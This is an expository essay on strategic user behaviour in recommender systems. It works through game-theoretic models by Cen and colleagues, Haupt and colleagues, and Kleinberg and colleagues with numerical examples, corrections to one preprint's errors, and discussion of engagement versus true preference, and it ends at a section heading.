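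A strategic user, who plans for the total effect of her actions, works all this out in advance. She picks the rule that pays best per round once the belief has settled, and assumes the worst if several models survive:

$$q^{*} = \arg\max_{q}\; \min_{\mu \in \Delta(S(q))}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(Z,B) - \lambda\, d\big(q(\cdot \mid Z),\, q^{\text{naive}}(\cdot \mid Z)\big)\big].$$

$S(q)$ is the set of surviving models, and $\Delta(S(q))$ is the set of beliefs that put all their weight on those models. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far her response to an item departs from the naive one, while $\lambda$ is the effort such a departure takes. Unlike the earlier sum over $T$ rounds, this formula leaves out everything that happens before the belief settles.

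### Two comedies she has to ignore

Suppose a platform offers ten horror films and ten comedies, and a user likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. She gains 1 from clicking on a film she likes, loses 1 from clicking on one she dislikes, and gets 0 from ignoring a film. The platform gains 1 from any click.

The platform has the three user models from the running example: horror only, comedy only, and anything. This time each model assumes that users ignore two in ten films of a kind they like, which is exactly how often this user ignores horror films. The algorithm fills 2% of slots at random and the rest in proportion to the estimated chance of a click.

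If the user is naive, she clicks on all ten films she likes. These clicks rule out both single-genre models, since each assigns zero probability to a click on the other genre. The only remaining model is of a user who clicks on anything, so the platform shows her all 20 films equally often. She likes half of what she sees, and both she and the platform earn 0.5 per round.

Now suppose she ignores the two comedies she likes. Under the "anything" model, she would ignore only one comedy in five, so each comedy she ignores multiplies the odds in favour of the horror-only model by five. After one click on a horror film and three ignored comedies, the platform's estimate of the probability that she watches only horror is 99.2%. The feed settles at 99% horror, of which she likes 80%, and both sides earn about 0.79 per round.

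Once the belief has settled, she loses very little through this restraint, because she departs from naive behaviour only when one of those two comedies appears, about once in 500 rounds. Her average loss is therefore $0.002\lambda$ per round, and she would prefer to be naive only if $\lambda$ exceeded 146. Clicking only on horror also remains better for her as long as the platform fills fewer than 75% of its slots at random.

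The example depends heavily on the horror-only model giving a horror fan zero chance of clicking on a comedy. Suppose the chance were 1% instead. In every ten comedies, the naive user clicks on two and ignores eight. This pattern would have a probability of about 0.00009 under the horror-only model, 56 times its probability under the "anything" model. The platform would then settle on horror even though she clicks on every comedy she likes, and she would earn about 0.79 without planning.

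The user has reason to plan because the platform's models can't represent exceptions. Cen and colleagues list this kind of misspecification as one reason users strategise, alongside moods the platform can't observe and algorithms that overreact to a click. Systems that describe each user with a long list of numbers probably make such crude errors less often, at least once they have plenty of data.

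### When user and platform gain together

Cen and colleagues prove that, with these payoffs, the platform never earns less from a strategic user than from a naive one. The platform counts all her clicks, while her own payoff is her clicks on films she likes minus her clicks on films she dislikes, so the platform always earns at least as much as she does. The two payoffs are equal for a naive user, because she never clicks on a film she dislikes. A strategic user earns at least as much as a naive one, since she could always choose to be naive, and the platform earns at least as much as the strategic user.

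The result also holds when the two payoffs are identical, because she is then maximising the platform's payoff along with her own. Unlike the platform, she knows that the two comedies are exceptions, and her clicks steer it towards a feed it couldn't have found with its own models. In the conference talk *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trustworthy Data-Driven Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) say the gain arises when payoffs are sufficiently aligned and the platform's models are misspecified.

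Alignment can fail in fairly ordinary ways, such as when advertisers pay more to appear beside comedies. The naive user clicks on a horror film in 40% of rounds and on a comedy in 10%, while the strategic user clicks on horror in 79% and almost never on comedy. The platform would earn less from the strategic user if a comedy click were worth more than about 3.9 times as much as a horror click.

The game has only one user, so her clicks can't affect anyone else's feed. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies users who intentionally distort their ratings to benefit others. In that model, these users have an incentive to do this, and nobody ends up worse off. Untruthful feedback does no harm to users in either case, but the horror fan acts only for herself.

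### Predicting the effect of downranking

A problem arises if the platform considers a new algorithm that downranks toxic films by multiplying the chance of showing each one by 0.01 and then rescaling the probabilities. Suppose its moderators label 17 of the 20 films as toxic: nine horror films, including all eight she likes, and the eight comedies she dislikes. The three unlabelled films are the two comedies she likes and one horror film she dislikes.

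To predict how many clicks the new algorithm would get, the platform uses its current estimate that she clicks on 80% of horror films and no comedies. The new algorithm would still give a horror-only user a feed that is 98% horror, so the platform predicts 0.785 clicks per round, slightly below the present 0.792. Based on this prediction, it would keep the old algorithm.

But a strategic user would change her rule in response to the new algorithm. The table shows the payoff per round under each rule she might reasonably follow. She and the platform receive the same payoff.

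| What she clicks on | What the platform concludes | Old algorithm | After downranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every film she likes | Clicks on anything | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Only the horror she likes | Horror only | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Only the comedies she likes | Comedy only | 0.20 | 0.96 |

After the change, her best rule is to click only on the two comedies. The comedy feed then consists almost entirely of those two films, and the platform's payoff rises to 0.96. The platform predicted a small loss, when it would have made a large gain. It couldn't have predicted the gain from its logs, which contained no sign that she liked the two comedies because she had been ignoring them.

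In Cen and colleagues' own proof, the user likes three-quarters of the horror films and half of the comedies, but the reasoning is the same. They show that for any division of the catalogue into two groups of at least four items, some combination of tastes, toxicity labels and constants produces this reversal.

Only part of the error comes from her planning. If she had kept clicking only on horror, the payoff would have been 0.07, also far below the predicted 0.785. The platform's models treat all horror films alike, so they don't account for the fact that downranking removes the good ones and leaves a bad one. This part of the error would also occur with a naive user who made the same clicks.

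The calculation also compares two separate long runs, each starting with all three models considered possible. A real platform would probably carry over its old belief, in which her years of clicking on horror have already reduced the probability of the comedy-only model to exactly zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again. Her best option would then be to click on everything she likes, for a payoff of 0.66, so the new algorithm really would lower the platform's payoff, and by much more than the platform predicted. She could reach 0.96 only by opening a new account.

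The labels matter most, since they match one person's tastes more closely than seems plausible. If the moderators had labelled half the films in each genre without regard to her tastes, leaving five unlabelled horror films of which she liked four, she would still like 80% of the horror feed. She would have no reason to change her rule, and the platform's prediction would be correct.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) considers users whose tastes change in response to recommendations. It proposes inferring a user's initial state from the logs, then estimating how another algorithm would have changed her from there. In Cen and colleagues' game, the user's tastes stay fixed and only her tactics change, so a similar remedy would be to infer her payoffs and calculate her best response to each algorithm. Cen and colleagues doubt this would work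 on a large platform, where users differ widely, much of what drives them can't be observed, and the number of possible feeds is enormous.

### A tiny change with a large effect

Proposition 6.13 is a more general result that does not depend on the platform's user models being crude. Even if the platform has a model close to any possible user behaviour, and however similar the new algorithm must be to the old one, there are user payoffs and a new algorithm for which the platform's prediction is badly wrong.

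The proof builds a user who is torn between two ways of behaving. Let $V$ be the platform's payoff from an interaction, and give the user the payoff

$$U = (V - c)^2$$

for some constant $c$. She then prefers outcomes in which the platform does very well or very badly to anything in between. Suppose that the rules open to her earn the platform between 0.2 and 0.8 on average and that $c$ is 0.5. Leaving random variation aside, she gets $0.3^2 = 0.09$ at either extreme, so the two are tied. A minute change to the algorithm can break the tie. If she had been at 0.8 and the change makes 0.2 very slightly better for her, she switches, and the platform's payoff drops by 0.6. Its logs came entirely from the other extreme.

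A draft of the paper by Cen and colleagues gives a more natural case. An Uber driver likes long rides and short rides but not those in between. The driver knows that Uber's system can cater to only one of these tastes, and so accepts only one kind of ride. Suppose long rides are worth \$30.00 an hour to the driver and short ones \$29.90, while Uber earns \$8 an hour from the long rides and \$5 from the short ones. The driver accepts only long rides, so Uber's records don't show that the driver also likes short ones. A price change that moves 20 cents an hour towards short rides would make the driver switch, and Uber would lose \$3 an hour.

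This can happen only if the user is nearly indifferent between two rules that earn the platform very different amounts. If the user and platform have identical payoffs, the platform is indifferent whenever she is, and her switching makes no difference to either. So the alignment that makes planning helpful under a fixed algorithm also protects the platform from this shock.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the headline. Let $\zeta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs the platform could predict across all its user models. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be lower and upper bounds on the variance of its payoff, over every possible belief and every possible user rule. The proposition then guarantees an error of at least

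$$\sqrt{\zeta^2 - 4(\beta - \alpha)},$$

give or take an arbitrarily small amount. If the variance is always the same, the error can be as large as $\zeta$, the full range. With $\zeta = 0.6$ and a variance that can differ by 0.05, the guaranteed error falls to 0.4.

For a platform that counts clicks, as in the horror and comedy example, the formula gives no guarantee. A user who never clicks produces a variance of 0, and one who clicks at random half the time produces a variance of 0.25, so $4(\beta - \alpha)$ equals 1, while $\zeta$ can't exceed 1. The bound is informative only when the platform's payoff depends mainly on which items it shows and little on how the user responds. Large errors can still occur on click-counting platforms, as in the toxicity example, but this proposition doesn't prove that they do.

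With naive users, the prediction works. For the same fine set of models, Cen and colleagues bound the error by

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(2L + 1)\sqrt{|\mathcal{B}|},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the spacing between models, $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of possible behaviours, and $L$ measures how sharply the feed can change when the belief changes. With two behaviours, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the prediction is within about 0.04 of the truth. By their estimate of the size of such a set, this would take around $10^{160}$ user models for just 20 films, so it is a statement about an ideal platform. It also excludes algorithms that always show the single top-scoring item, because a tiny change in belief can then replace the whole feed.

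These results bear on how companies test new algorithms. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) proposes replacing many live tests with simulated users trained on logs, and suggests trusting a simulation more when the new algorithm is close to those that produced the training data. Proposition 6.13 describes users for whom this closeness does not make the simulation more trustworthy.

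But a platform has millions of users, and they are unlikely to reach their tipping points together. If one user in a hundred is close enough to a tie to switch, and the platform's payoff from each user who switches falls from 0.8 to 0.2, its average payoff per user falls by only 0.006. The rule of thumb about closeness may therefore work well for the whole population even if it fails for a few users.

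*Minimizing Live Experiments* also recommends training the simulation on data from many algorithms, which a large service runs anyway, so that it learns patterns that hold under all of them. That should help with strategic users too, as long as they had time to adapt to each algorithm before the platform replaced it.

### When a richer set of user models backfires

Cen and colleagues show that when users are strategic, adding user models can lower a platform's payoff, even though it can help the platform describe people more accurately. This is because users may depend on the platform's mistakes. The horror fan gets her good feed because the platform wrongly concludes that she never enjoys a comedy, and a new model could correct that mistake.

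To see how, we can make the three original models stricter, so that each assumes users ignore only one in a thousand films of a kind they like. The horror fan can still get her horror feed by ignoring comedies, because both remaining models are equally wrong about the horror films she skips. We can then add a fourth model, of a user who clicks on 40% of everything.

She clicks on eight of every ten horror films and skips the other two. The horror-only model gives this a probability of about one in a million, and the fourth model gives it a probability about 240 times as high. Her refusal to click on comedies still favours the horror-only model, but not by enough to outweigh this. The platform settles on the fourth model and goes back to showing her everything equally often.

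She can get the horror feed back only by skipping fewer horror films. To keep the platform convinced, she has to click on the two she dislikes about 37% of the time. With these tastes, the richer set therefore lowers her payoff from 0.79 to 0.72, though naive behaviour would give her only 0.50. The platform's payoff rises to 0.87 because it also gains from her reluctant clicks.

The platform loses if the user finds it too burdensome to keep up the pretence. In their proof, Cen and colleagues therefore consider a user who likes half of the horror films and only one comedy.

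| User's tastes | Models | Her payoff | Platform's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 horror, 2 comedies | Three | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 8 horror, 2 comedies | Four | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 5 horror, 1 comedy | Three | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 horror, 1 comedy | Four | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The user with fewer favourites would get a payoff of only about 0.12 if she clicked on enough horror to keep her feed. She does better by clicking only on the six films she likes and accepting the even mix, which lowers the platform's payoff from 0.50 to 0.30.

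Strategic behaviour is not the only problem. The fourth model also serves some naive users badly, because the stricter models left so little leeway. A naive user who likes eight horror films and no comedies produces exactly the same clicks as the original horror fan did before the fourth model was added. She too would lose her horror feed, and the platform's payoff from her would fall from 0.79 to 0.40.

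The general version, Proposition 6.14, excludes this problem by assuming that a larger set of models never hurts the platform as long as the user's behaviour stays the same. Any loss must then come from a change in her behaviour. The proof starts with a platform that has only one user model and so treats everybody alike. For example, it might treat everybody as a documentary fan. A user who wants documentaries can then click on gossip too, because her clicks don't affect what she is shown next. Then the platform adds a model of a gossip fan, which fits her clicks better. To keep documentaries in her feed, she stops clicking on gossip, and the platform loses those clicks.

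Cen and colleagues call the example in this proof "rather contrived" but consider the principle behind it quite general. That seems fair, since a person who has used a service for years without consequences for the occasional guilty click may well become more careful when the service gets better at detecting such clicks. The corresponding result for naive users, that more models never hurt, follows directly from the assumption that they are naive, so it isn't independent evidence that users behave naively.

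### How much the user has to know

The strategic user is assumed to know the algorithm and the full set of user models, which no real user does. Li and colleagues describe people who steer their feeds using "folk theories" of how the algorithm works. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that full knowledge is a strong assumption and leave imperfect knowledge to future work, but they argue in a footnote that it will only make the effects worse.

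The footnote is right about some users. If a rumour spreads that lingering on a post fills the feed with similar posts, people may start scrolling faster even though the platform has changed nothing. Predictions of next month's behaviour based on last month's logs would then be wrong, even under the same algorithm. Many users might also change their behaviour at once, so averaging across them would not remove the error.

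Other kinds of ignorance make planning less of a problem. Someone who thinks her clicks have no effect will behave naively, and her data will satisfy the exogeneity assumption. Someone who doesn't notice that the algorithm has changed will keep responding as before, so a platform with good enough models could predict her behaviour from old logs. This matters most for Proposition 6.13, in which the change may be arbitrarily small. A driver can probably notice a new fare, but a viewer seems much less likely to notice a change of one part in a thousand in the probability of seeing each video.

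The order of moves matters too. Shirali reverses it, so that the user first commits to a way of engaging, then the platform observes it and the algorithm responds optimally. His game also assumes full information, meaning that users know their rewards and the platform can observe their strategies. Cen and colleagues' version suits a company that announces how its system works and lets people adapt, while Shirali's suits a user with firm habits and a system that keeps retraining on them. Neither game has the platform revise its algorithm specifically to counter strategic users. Cen and colleagues discuss that possibility informally, suggesting that if Facebook switched from likes to dwell time because users had become careful with likes, users could learn to be careful about how they scroll as well. They recommend designing systems so that users have no reason to plan.

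### What the long run leaves out

Because only the settled belief counts, the strategic user will accept any temporary loss for a permanent improvement. Leaving out temporary losses makes little difference in the horror and comedy example, because she misses only 0.6 enjoyable clicks on average by ignoring the three comedies at the start, and the better feed makes up for that in about two rounds.

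The assumption matters much more on a platform that learns slowly. If the platform showed an even mix until she had ignored 500 comedies, that would take 1,000 rounds, and she would miss 100 clicks she would have enjoyed. She would then need about 340 more rounds to make up for them. The user in the formula would accept this, but a person who expects to use the service for a month might not.

The choice also determines whether the platform can discourage planning by waiting before it uses new data. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) studies people who discount later payoffs, as Shirali's user does. If the learner collects feedback in batches and acts on it only after a delay, these people gain less from manipulation and behave almost as if they were naive. The learner then needs a method that tolerates the small distortion that remains.

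In the horror example, suppose the user values each round 1% less than the one before it. The better feed is worth about 29 to her if it starts immediately, far more than the 1 she would gain by clicking on a comedy she likes. If her click affects the feed only after 500 rounds, the better feed is worth about 0.19 to her now, so she clicks on the comedy.

Cen and colleagues reject this solution. They argue that people think about how a platform will use their data without much regard for when the consequences will arrive, so a delay wouldn't stop them from planning. Their limiting formula reflects this view, since a finite delay has no effect on long-run outcomes. The view may accurately describe someone who avoids a video on principle because "the algorithm will remember". But people also learn that clicks have consequences when their feeds change soon afterwards, and a long delay would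 make that connection harder to notice. The delay would also be a drawback for the platform, because a new user would have to wait much longer for a feed that reflected her tastes.

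## How planning can hurt users with minority tastes

On a real platform, unlike in Cen and colleagues' one-user game, people with similar tastes leave similar records, and the platform learns from all of them at once. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata model this situation in *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023) and conclude that planning makes people act more like a stereotype of their own group, which is especially unfair to users with minority tastes. In Caltech's announcement of a talk on the model, also titled *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023), Podimata says these users cannot enjoy mainstream content without losing the content that only they like.

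All this happens in a model where the platform and its users have the same goal. But the main example in the 2023 preprint contains errors, and correcting them changes which users are harmed.

### A record made during the cold start

The platform sorts its content into types, and a user likes an item of type $j$ with probability $\theta_j$. During the cold start, the platform shows her a mixture of types at fixed exposure rates $p_j$. She chooses a plan, which is the share $a_j$ of each type that she will consume. Her payoffs are the same as in the horror and comedy example (1 for an item she likes, −1 for one she dislikes, 0 for one she ignores). She can tell which items she likes, so she consumes those first. Her expected payoff from the cold start is

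$$\sum_j p_j\left(2\min(\theta_j, a_j) - a_j\right).$$

Suppose a naive user likes 90% of comedies. If she consumes 60% of the comedies she is shown, she likes all of those she consumes and gains 0.6 per comedy shown. If she consumes 90%, she gains 0.9, and if she consumes all of them, she gains $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Each extra comedy adds to her payoff until she runs out of ones she likes, and then subtracts from it, so her payoff peaks at $a_j = \theta_j$. Her consumption rate therefore equals her probability of liking that type of content, which is the quantity the platform is trying to estimate.

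The platform sees only how many items of each type she consumed, not this rate. The number for type $j$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $p_j a_j$, so she consumes none with probability $e^{-p_j a_j}$. The platform uses these counts to pick one type of content to show her from then on. Her payoff in this recommendation phase is $w\,\theta_j$, where $j$ is the type it picked and $w$ is the weight of the future. The platform's payoff equals hers in both phases.

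A strategic user chooses the plan that is best for her over the two phases combined. In what Haupt and colleagues call a "naive platform equilibrium", the platform ignores this. It treats consumption rates as tastes and chooses the policy that would be best if that were correct. Users know the policy and respond with the plans that are best for them, which generate the data the platform observes. The platform can't discover its mistake from these data, because naive users with the tastes it infers would generate the same data.

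### Avoiding what everyone likes

The main example has two groups of users and three types of content. The entries below are the probabilities of liking an item, with the free parameter $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1.

| | Majority content | Mainstream content | Minority content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority user | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Minority user | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each type has an exposure rate of 1/3, and the rates add up to 1, so a user considers only about one item in the whole cold start. The future has a weight of 2, so it counts for as much as two more items.

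If the platform follows the policy that Haupt and colleagues propose, it shows minority content to users who have consumed some of it and to users who have consumed nothing at all. It shows everyone else majority content.

Under this policy, a minority user who consumes honestly is in trouble if she happens to consume some mainstream content and no minority content. The chance of this is $e^{-0.3}(1 - e^{-0.3})$, or about 19%. Her total payoff is

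$$0.3 + 0.3 + 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.808 \approx 2.05.$$

If she ignores all mainstream content, she gives up 0.3 in the cold start, but the platform never misclassifies her as a majority user. Her total is then $0.3 + 1.8 = 2.10$, so she does slightly better by avoiding content she likes. If the future were weighted below about 1.74, she would do better to consume honestly.

In the preprint, the minority user also consumes all the minority content she is shown, including the tenth of it that she dislikes. This result comes from a payoff formula that omits the exposure rates when calculating her chance of getting minority content. With the rates included, consuming all the minority content lowers her total to 2.07. She has no reason to do so, because avoiding mainstream content already ensures that the platform classifies her correctly.

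Haupt and colleagues have majority users consume honestly, but a majority user can raise her total slightly, from 1.572 to 1.573, by consuming all mainstream content, since this makes an empty record less likely. Their formula for the size of the minority also has a sign error, so it gives 57% of all users instead of 43%.

The printed behaviour is therefore not an exact equilibrium. In a nearby equilibrium, minority users consume 90% of minority content and nothing else, while majority users consume all majority and mainstream content. The platform's policy is optimal against these plans if the minority makes up at least 43.5% of users. The platform also has to break a tie between majority and mainstream content in favour of majority content, because majority users now appear to like both equally.

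### The majority does worse

A majority user who consumes honestly has a 53% chance of finishing this very short cold start with an empty record. If she does, the platform shows her minority content, which she never likes. About 73% of all users end up with minority content. The majority user's total is 1.57, well below the minority user's 2.10, even though the example is meant to show that planning is unfair to minorities.

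Minority users get less than the platform could offer them. Every user likes 90% of mainstream content, so it is a safe choice when the platform is unsure about a user. The table compares the given policy with two others that use mainstream content.

| What the platform shows | How users behave | Minority user's payoff | Majority user's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority content after an empty record | Best response to the policy | 2.10 | 1.57 |
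| Mainstream content to everyone | Honestly | 2.40 | 2.43 |
| Mainstream content only if the user consumed neither group's content | Honestly | 2.40 | 2.49 |

Even a platform with no personalisation would serve both groups better. Haupt and colleagues use a similar comparison to show that planning can reduce welfare.

A naive platform misses this option. Its policy leads minority users to avoid mainstream content, so it finds none in their records, concludes that they don't like any, and keeps the policy.

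But the same tastes also allow a much better outcome. Suppose everyone consumes honestly and the platform follows the policy in the last row. A minority user then likes 90% of what she sees whether or not the platform recognises her, so she has nothing to gain by distorting her record. The platform has no reason to change its policy either, as long as the minority makes up more than about 10% of users, so this is also a naive platform equilibrium.

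Haupt and his co-authors seem to have softened the claim. A revised abstract for the paper, given in Haupt's *Curriculum Vitæ*, mentions equilibria where the minority does not under-consume universally liked content. It still claims that users accentuate their differences without any conflict of interest, and that the majority engages in less wasteful signalling.

This is consistent with Cen and colleagues' finding that an aligned user's planning helps the platform, because they hold the algorithm fixed. Under a fixed policy, the minority user's restraint raises the shared payoff from 2.05 to 2.10. The harm comes when the platform chooses its policy from records that this restraint has distorted.

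### When the minority is small

A group with 43% of users is nearly half the population, and the result changes when the group is much smaller. If its share is below 10%, the platform's best guess is that a user who consumed neither group's content belongs to the majority, so it shows her majority content. A minority user can then consume mainstream content whenever she likes it, because doing so no longer affects what she is shown. The platform will show her minority content only if she has a record of consuming it.

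In this case the claim about over-consumption is correct. A minority user who consumes all minority content, including items she dislikes, gets 1.077, compared with 1.067 if she is honest. These plans and the platform's policy form an exact equilibrium. The minority user is far worse off than the majority user, who gets 2.63.

Planning explains little of that gap, though, since an honest minority user would get almost the same payoff. She does badly because the platform has little evidence about her and recommends what most people like. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, studies this problem in a setting without planning. The platform tries to please everyone but sees only a noisy measurement of each user's taste. If the noise affects both groups symmetrically, minority content's share of recommendations can't exceed the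 minority's share of users.

Suppose 10% of users belong to the minority, and each group's measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the distance between the two groups' averages. By Haupt's formula, the platform shows the right content to 98% of majority users but only 46% of minority users.

Lopsided noise can reverse the result. If the measurement flags every minority user along with an equal number of majority users, the platform can show minority content to everyone it flags. All minority users then get what they like, compared with 89% of the majority. Haupt's thesis, *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences* (2025), suggests that users may create such noise through sacrifices that make their tastes easier to measure. The minority users who avoid mainstream content in the 2023 example do this, which is why they fare better than the majority.

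Real data also show a disadvantage for niche tastes. In *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, Kowald (2025) split 3,000 users from each of three datasets, covering music, films and anime, into equal groups by their interest in popular items. Two standard algorithms made their least accurate predictions for the group with the least interest. For films, one algorithm's average error was 0.80 points on a five-point scale for this group and 0.72 for the group that liked popular films most. Kowald links the gap to the algorithms' tendency to favour popular items, which doesn't depend on planning.

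*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* proves a more extreme version of the same problem. In its model, the platform pools everyone's ratings and keeps only the strongest patterns, and majority and minority users like entirely different items. If everyone rates honestly and the minority's patterns are too weak to keep, every majority user gets her favourite item while every minority user gets a popular item she doesn't like. Majority users can help by strategically boosting a niche item until the platform detects it. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, such boosting improved recommendations for the readers it targeted and hardly affected overall accuracy.

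### The general theorems

Haupt and colleagues also prove that if users care enough about the future, some will distort their consumption. Their Theorem 3.2 assumes that the platform serves at least two types of content, no user is exactly indifferent between the types it serves, and every $\theta_j$ is strictly between 0 and 1.

The reasoning is fairly simple. Records are noisy, so an honest user always runs some risk that the platform will misclassify her. Suppose that avoiding one type of content, $j$, reduces this risk enough to raise her future payoff by $C$ for each unit of weight on the future. Avoiding it costs her at most $\theta_j$ in the cold start, however long the future is. She therefore gains from avoiding it once

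$$w > \frac{\theta_j}{C}.$$

The majority and minority example doesn't meet these conditions, since some of its probabilities are exactly 0 or 1 and the minority likes mainstream and minority content equally. That tie makes the honest equilibrium possible. If minority users liked 95% of minority content instead of 90%, they would gain from being recognised, and would start to over-consume minority content once the weight on the future reached about 27.

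Theorem 3.4 is about the harm that members of a group do to one another by distorting their consumption. It assumes two kinds of user and considers one member whose own plan stays the same. According to the theorem, she is at least as well off when the rest of her group consume honestly and the platform adjusts its policy as she is when the others distort their consumption. Haupt and colleagues explain that distortion gives the platform an exaggerated picture of the group, so the platform is slower to recognise a member whose record is less typical.

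This effect can be large when the minority makes up 9.8% of users. If the whole group over-consumes minority content, the platform expects its members to leave clear records and treats unclear ones as the majority's. Each member then gets a payoff of 1.08. If the others consumed honestly, unclear records would be slightly more likely to come from the minority, and the platform would switch to showing mainstream content for them. The payoff of a member who over-consumes would then rise to 2.37. The jump is this big only because 9.8% is right at the tipping point.

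However, the theorem is not true in general, because members can also benefit from each other's distortion. Suppose that each group likes all of its own content, none of the other's and half of mainstream content, that the minority makes up 47% of users, and that the future has a weight of 1.6. In one equilibrium, minority users avoid mainstream content, the platform treats an empty record as a sign of a minority user, and each minority user's payoff is 1.93. If the other minority users stopped avoiding mainstream content, an empty record would no longer suggest a minority user, and the platform would show majority content instead. A minority user who kept to the same plan would then get 0.79. The claim of harm within the group therefore needs further conditions, and the printed proof does not account for how much the group's size affects the platform's guess.

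Some users complain that platforms treat them as stereotypes. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) cites interviews by Simpson and Semaan in which LGBTQ+ users felt that TikTok pigeonholed them into normative queer identities. This fits the exaggerated picture in the model, but a platform could give the same impression without any planning, just by grouping people crudely.

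### How long a first impression lasts

The incentive to distort consumption depends heavily on how much the platform learns before it decides. If a user considered about 30 items in the cold start instead of one, the given policy would misclassify an honest minority user only about once in 8,000 times. She would then have no reason to distort her consumption unless the future counted for at least 9,000 items. That is a lot of films but a possible number of short videos, so the incentive could remain on some platforms.

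The model also assumes that the platform picks one type of content based on a user's early behaviour and never changes it. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that real systems keep learning during the recommendation phase. A minority user who gets the wrong content can then correct the platform by ignoring it and consuming something else, so a bad start harms her less. But users may also plan each later click. Haupt and colleagues suggest that the forces in their model probably operate in such systems too, and their proposed remedies include a promise to ignore mainstream consumption, but they don't analyse a platform that keeps learning.

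## The view that immediate choices misstate preference even without planning

Cen and colleagues' model uses a single function for a user's immediate enjoyment and her true preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan separate the two in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips, the host concludes that she wants more and refills it, and she goes home wishing she had eaten less. She wasn't trying to influence the host, who was only trying to please her.

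Kleinberg and colleagues leave profit out of their model and assume that the platform wants its users to be happy. The platform goes wrong because it judges their happiness by how long they stay.

### Two selves and one feed

In the model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time, and two selves share control of when she stops. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. The item appeals to it with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness, and the user then moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

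Each item is worth $v$ on average to the reflective self, as long as she still wants to continue. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that she does. Otherwise, further items are worth nothing to her. Each item also takes time she could have spent on something else worth $W$ to her. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's true preferences.

A session therefore has two phases. Until she has had enough, she gains $v - W$ per item, and this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that, she stays only while the impulsive self keeps pulling her on to the next item. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs her $W$. Adding up the phases gives

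$$\text{utility} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The reflective self foresees all this. If the utility would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose $W = 1$, $v = 2$ and $q = 0.8$, so that she wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish.

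| Moreishness | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

If moreishness rises any further, she stops visiting, and her session length drops from 10 to zero. A platform that kept making its content more moreish would see engagement rise steadily until she abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

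The platform can't detect this problem from session length alone. If the content had no moreishness but held her real interest for longer, with $q = 0.875$, she would also stay for eight items, but her utility would be 8 instead of 2.

The economic argument for trusting watch time was that a viewer gives up whatever else she could have done with those minutes. In the second phase she still gives that up, but without weighing it. Her decision to open the app is better evidence of what she prefers, because her reflective self makes it. With no moreishness, she opens the app whenever her time elsewhere is worth less than 2 per item, but at a moreishness of 0.75 she opens it only if her time is worth less than 1.25. Moreish content can therefore produce longer sessions from fewer visitors, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms track both session length and the number of visitors.

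This view mainly undermines the third of the naive model's three claims. The user's clicks don't change what the feed shows her next, so she has no reason to steer it. As long as she keeps visiting, the platform can correctly predict from its logs that a feed that is harder to stop using will keep her longer, but it is wrong to conclude that she will like that feed better.

### Salad and chips

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly the best a platform can do for its users if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. Under those conditions, sessions can become much longer only if users really want to stay. In the same way, a host would be right to refill a bowl of salad that guests had emptied. On a conference poster, they give the example of calculus tutorials, where the most viewed one might simply be the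 best.

More exactly, suppose that moreishness never exceeds $\alpha$, that the value per item stays within $\beta$ of some typical value $v_0$, and that the best possible feed would produce sessions of $T^*$ items. With $W = 1$, the user loses at most

$$2\beta T^* + \frac{\alpha(v_0 + \beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

when the platform maximises engagement instead of utility. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, $v_0$ is 2 and $T^*$ is 10, the most she can lose is about 1.1, out of a utility of about 10. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the limit rises to about 3.1.

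The condition about equal value matters even for a user with no impulsive self. Suppose a clear set of tutorials is worth 3 per video and answers her question in five videos, while a rambling set is worth 1.5 per video and takes ten. Her utility is 10 from the clear set and 5 from the rambling one, which gets twice the engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best feed, the most engaging feed must either be more moreish or hold her longer with less valuable items.

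More moreish content may also be better, as with a gripping documentary. Suppose that in the earlier example the value per item rises with moreishness, so that $v = 2 + 0.8p$. Her utility then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at $p = 0.5$, where sessions last six items. A platform that maximised engagement would help her up to that point, but would then harm her by carrying on to about $p = 0.9$, where sessions last nearly 14 items and her utility is zero.

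### What Twitter users said about their feeds

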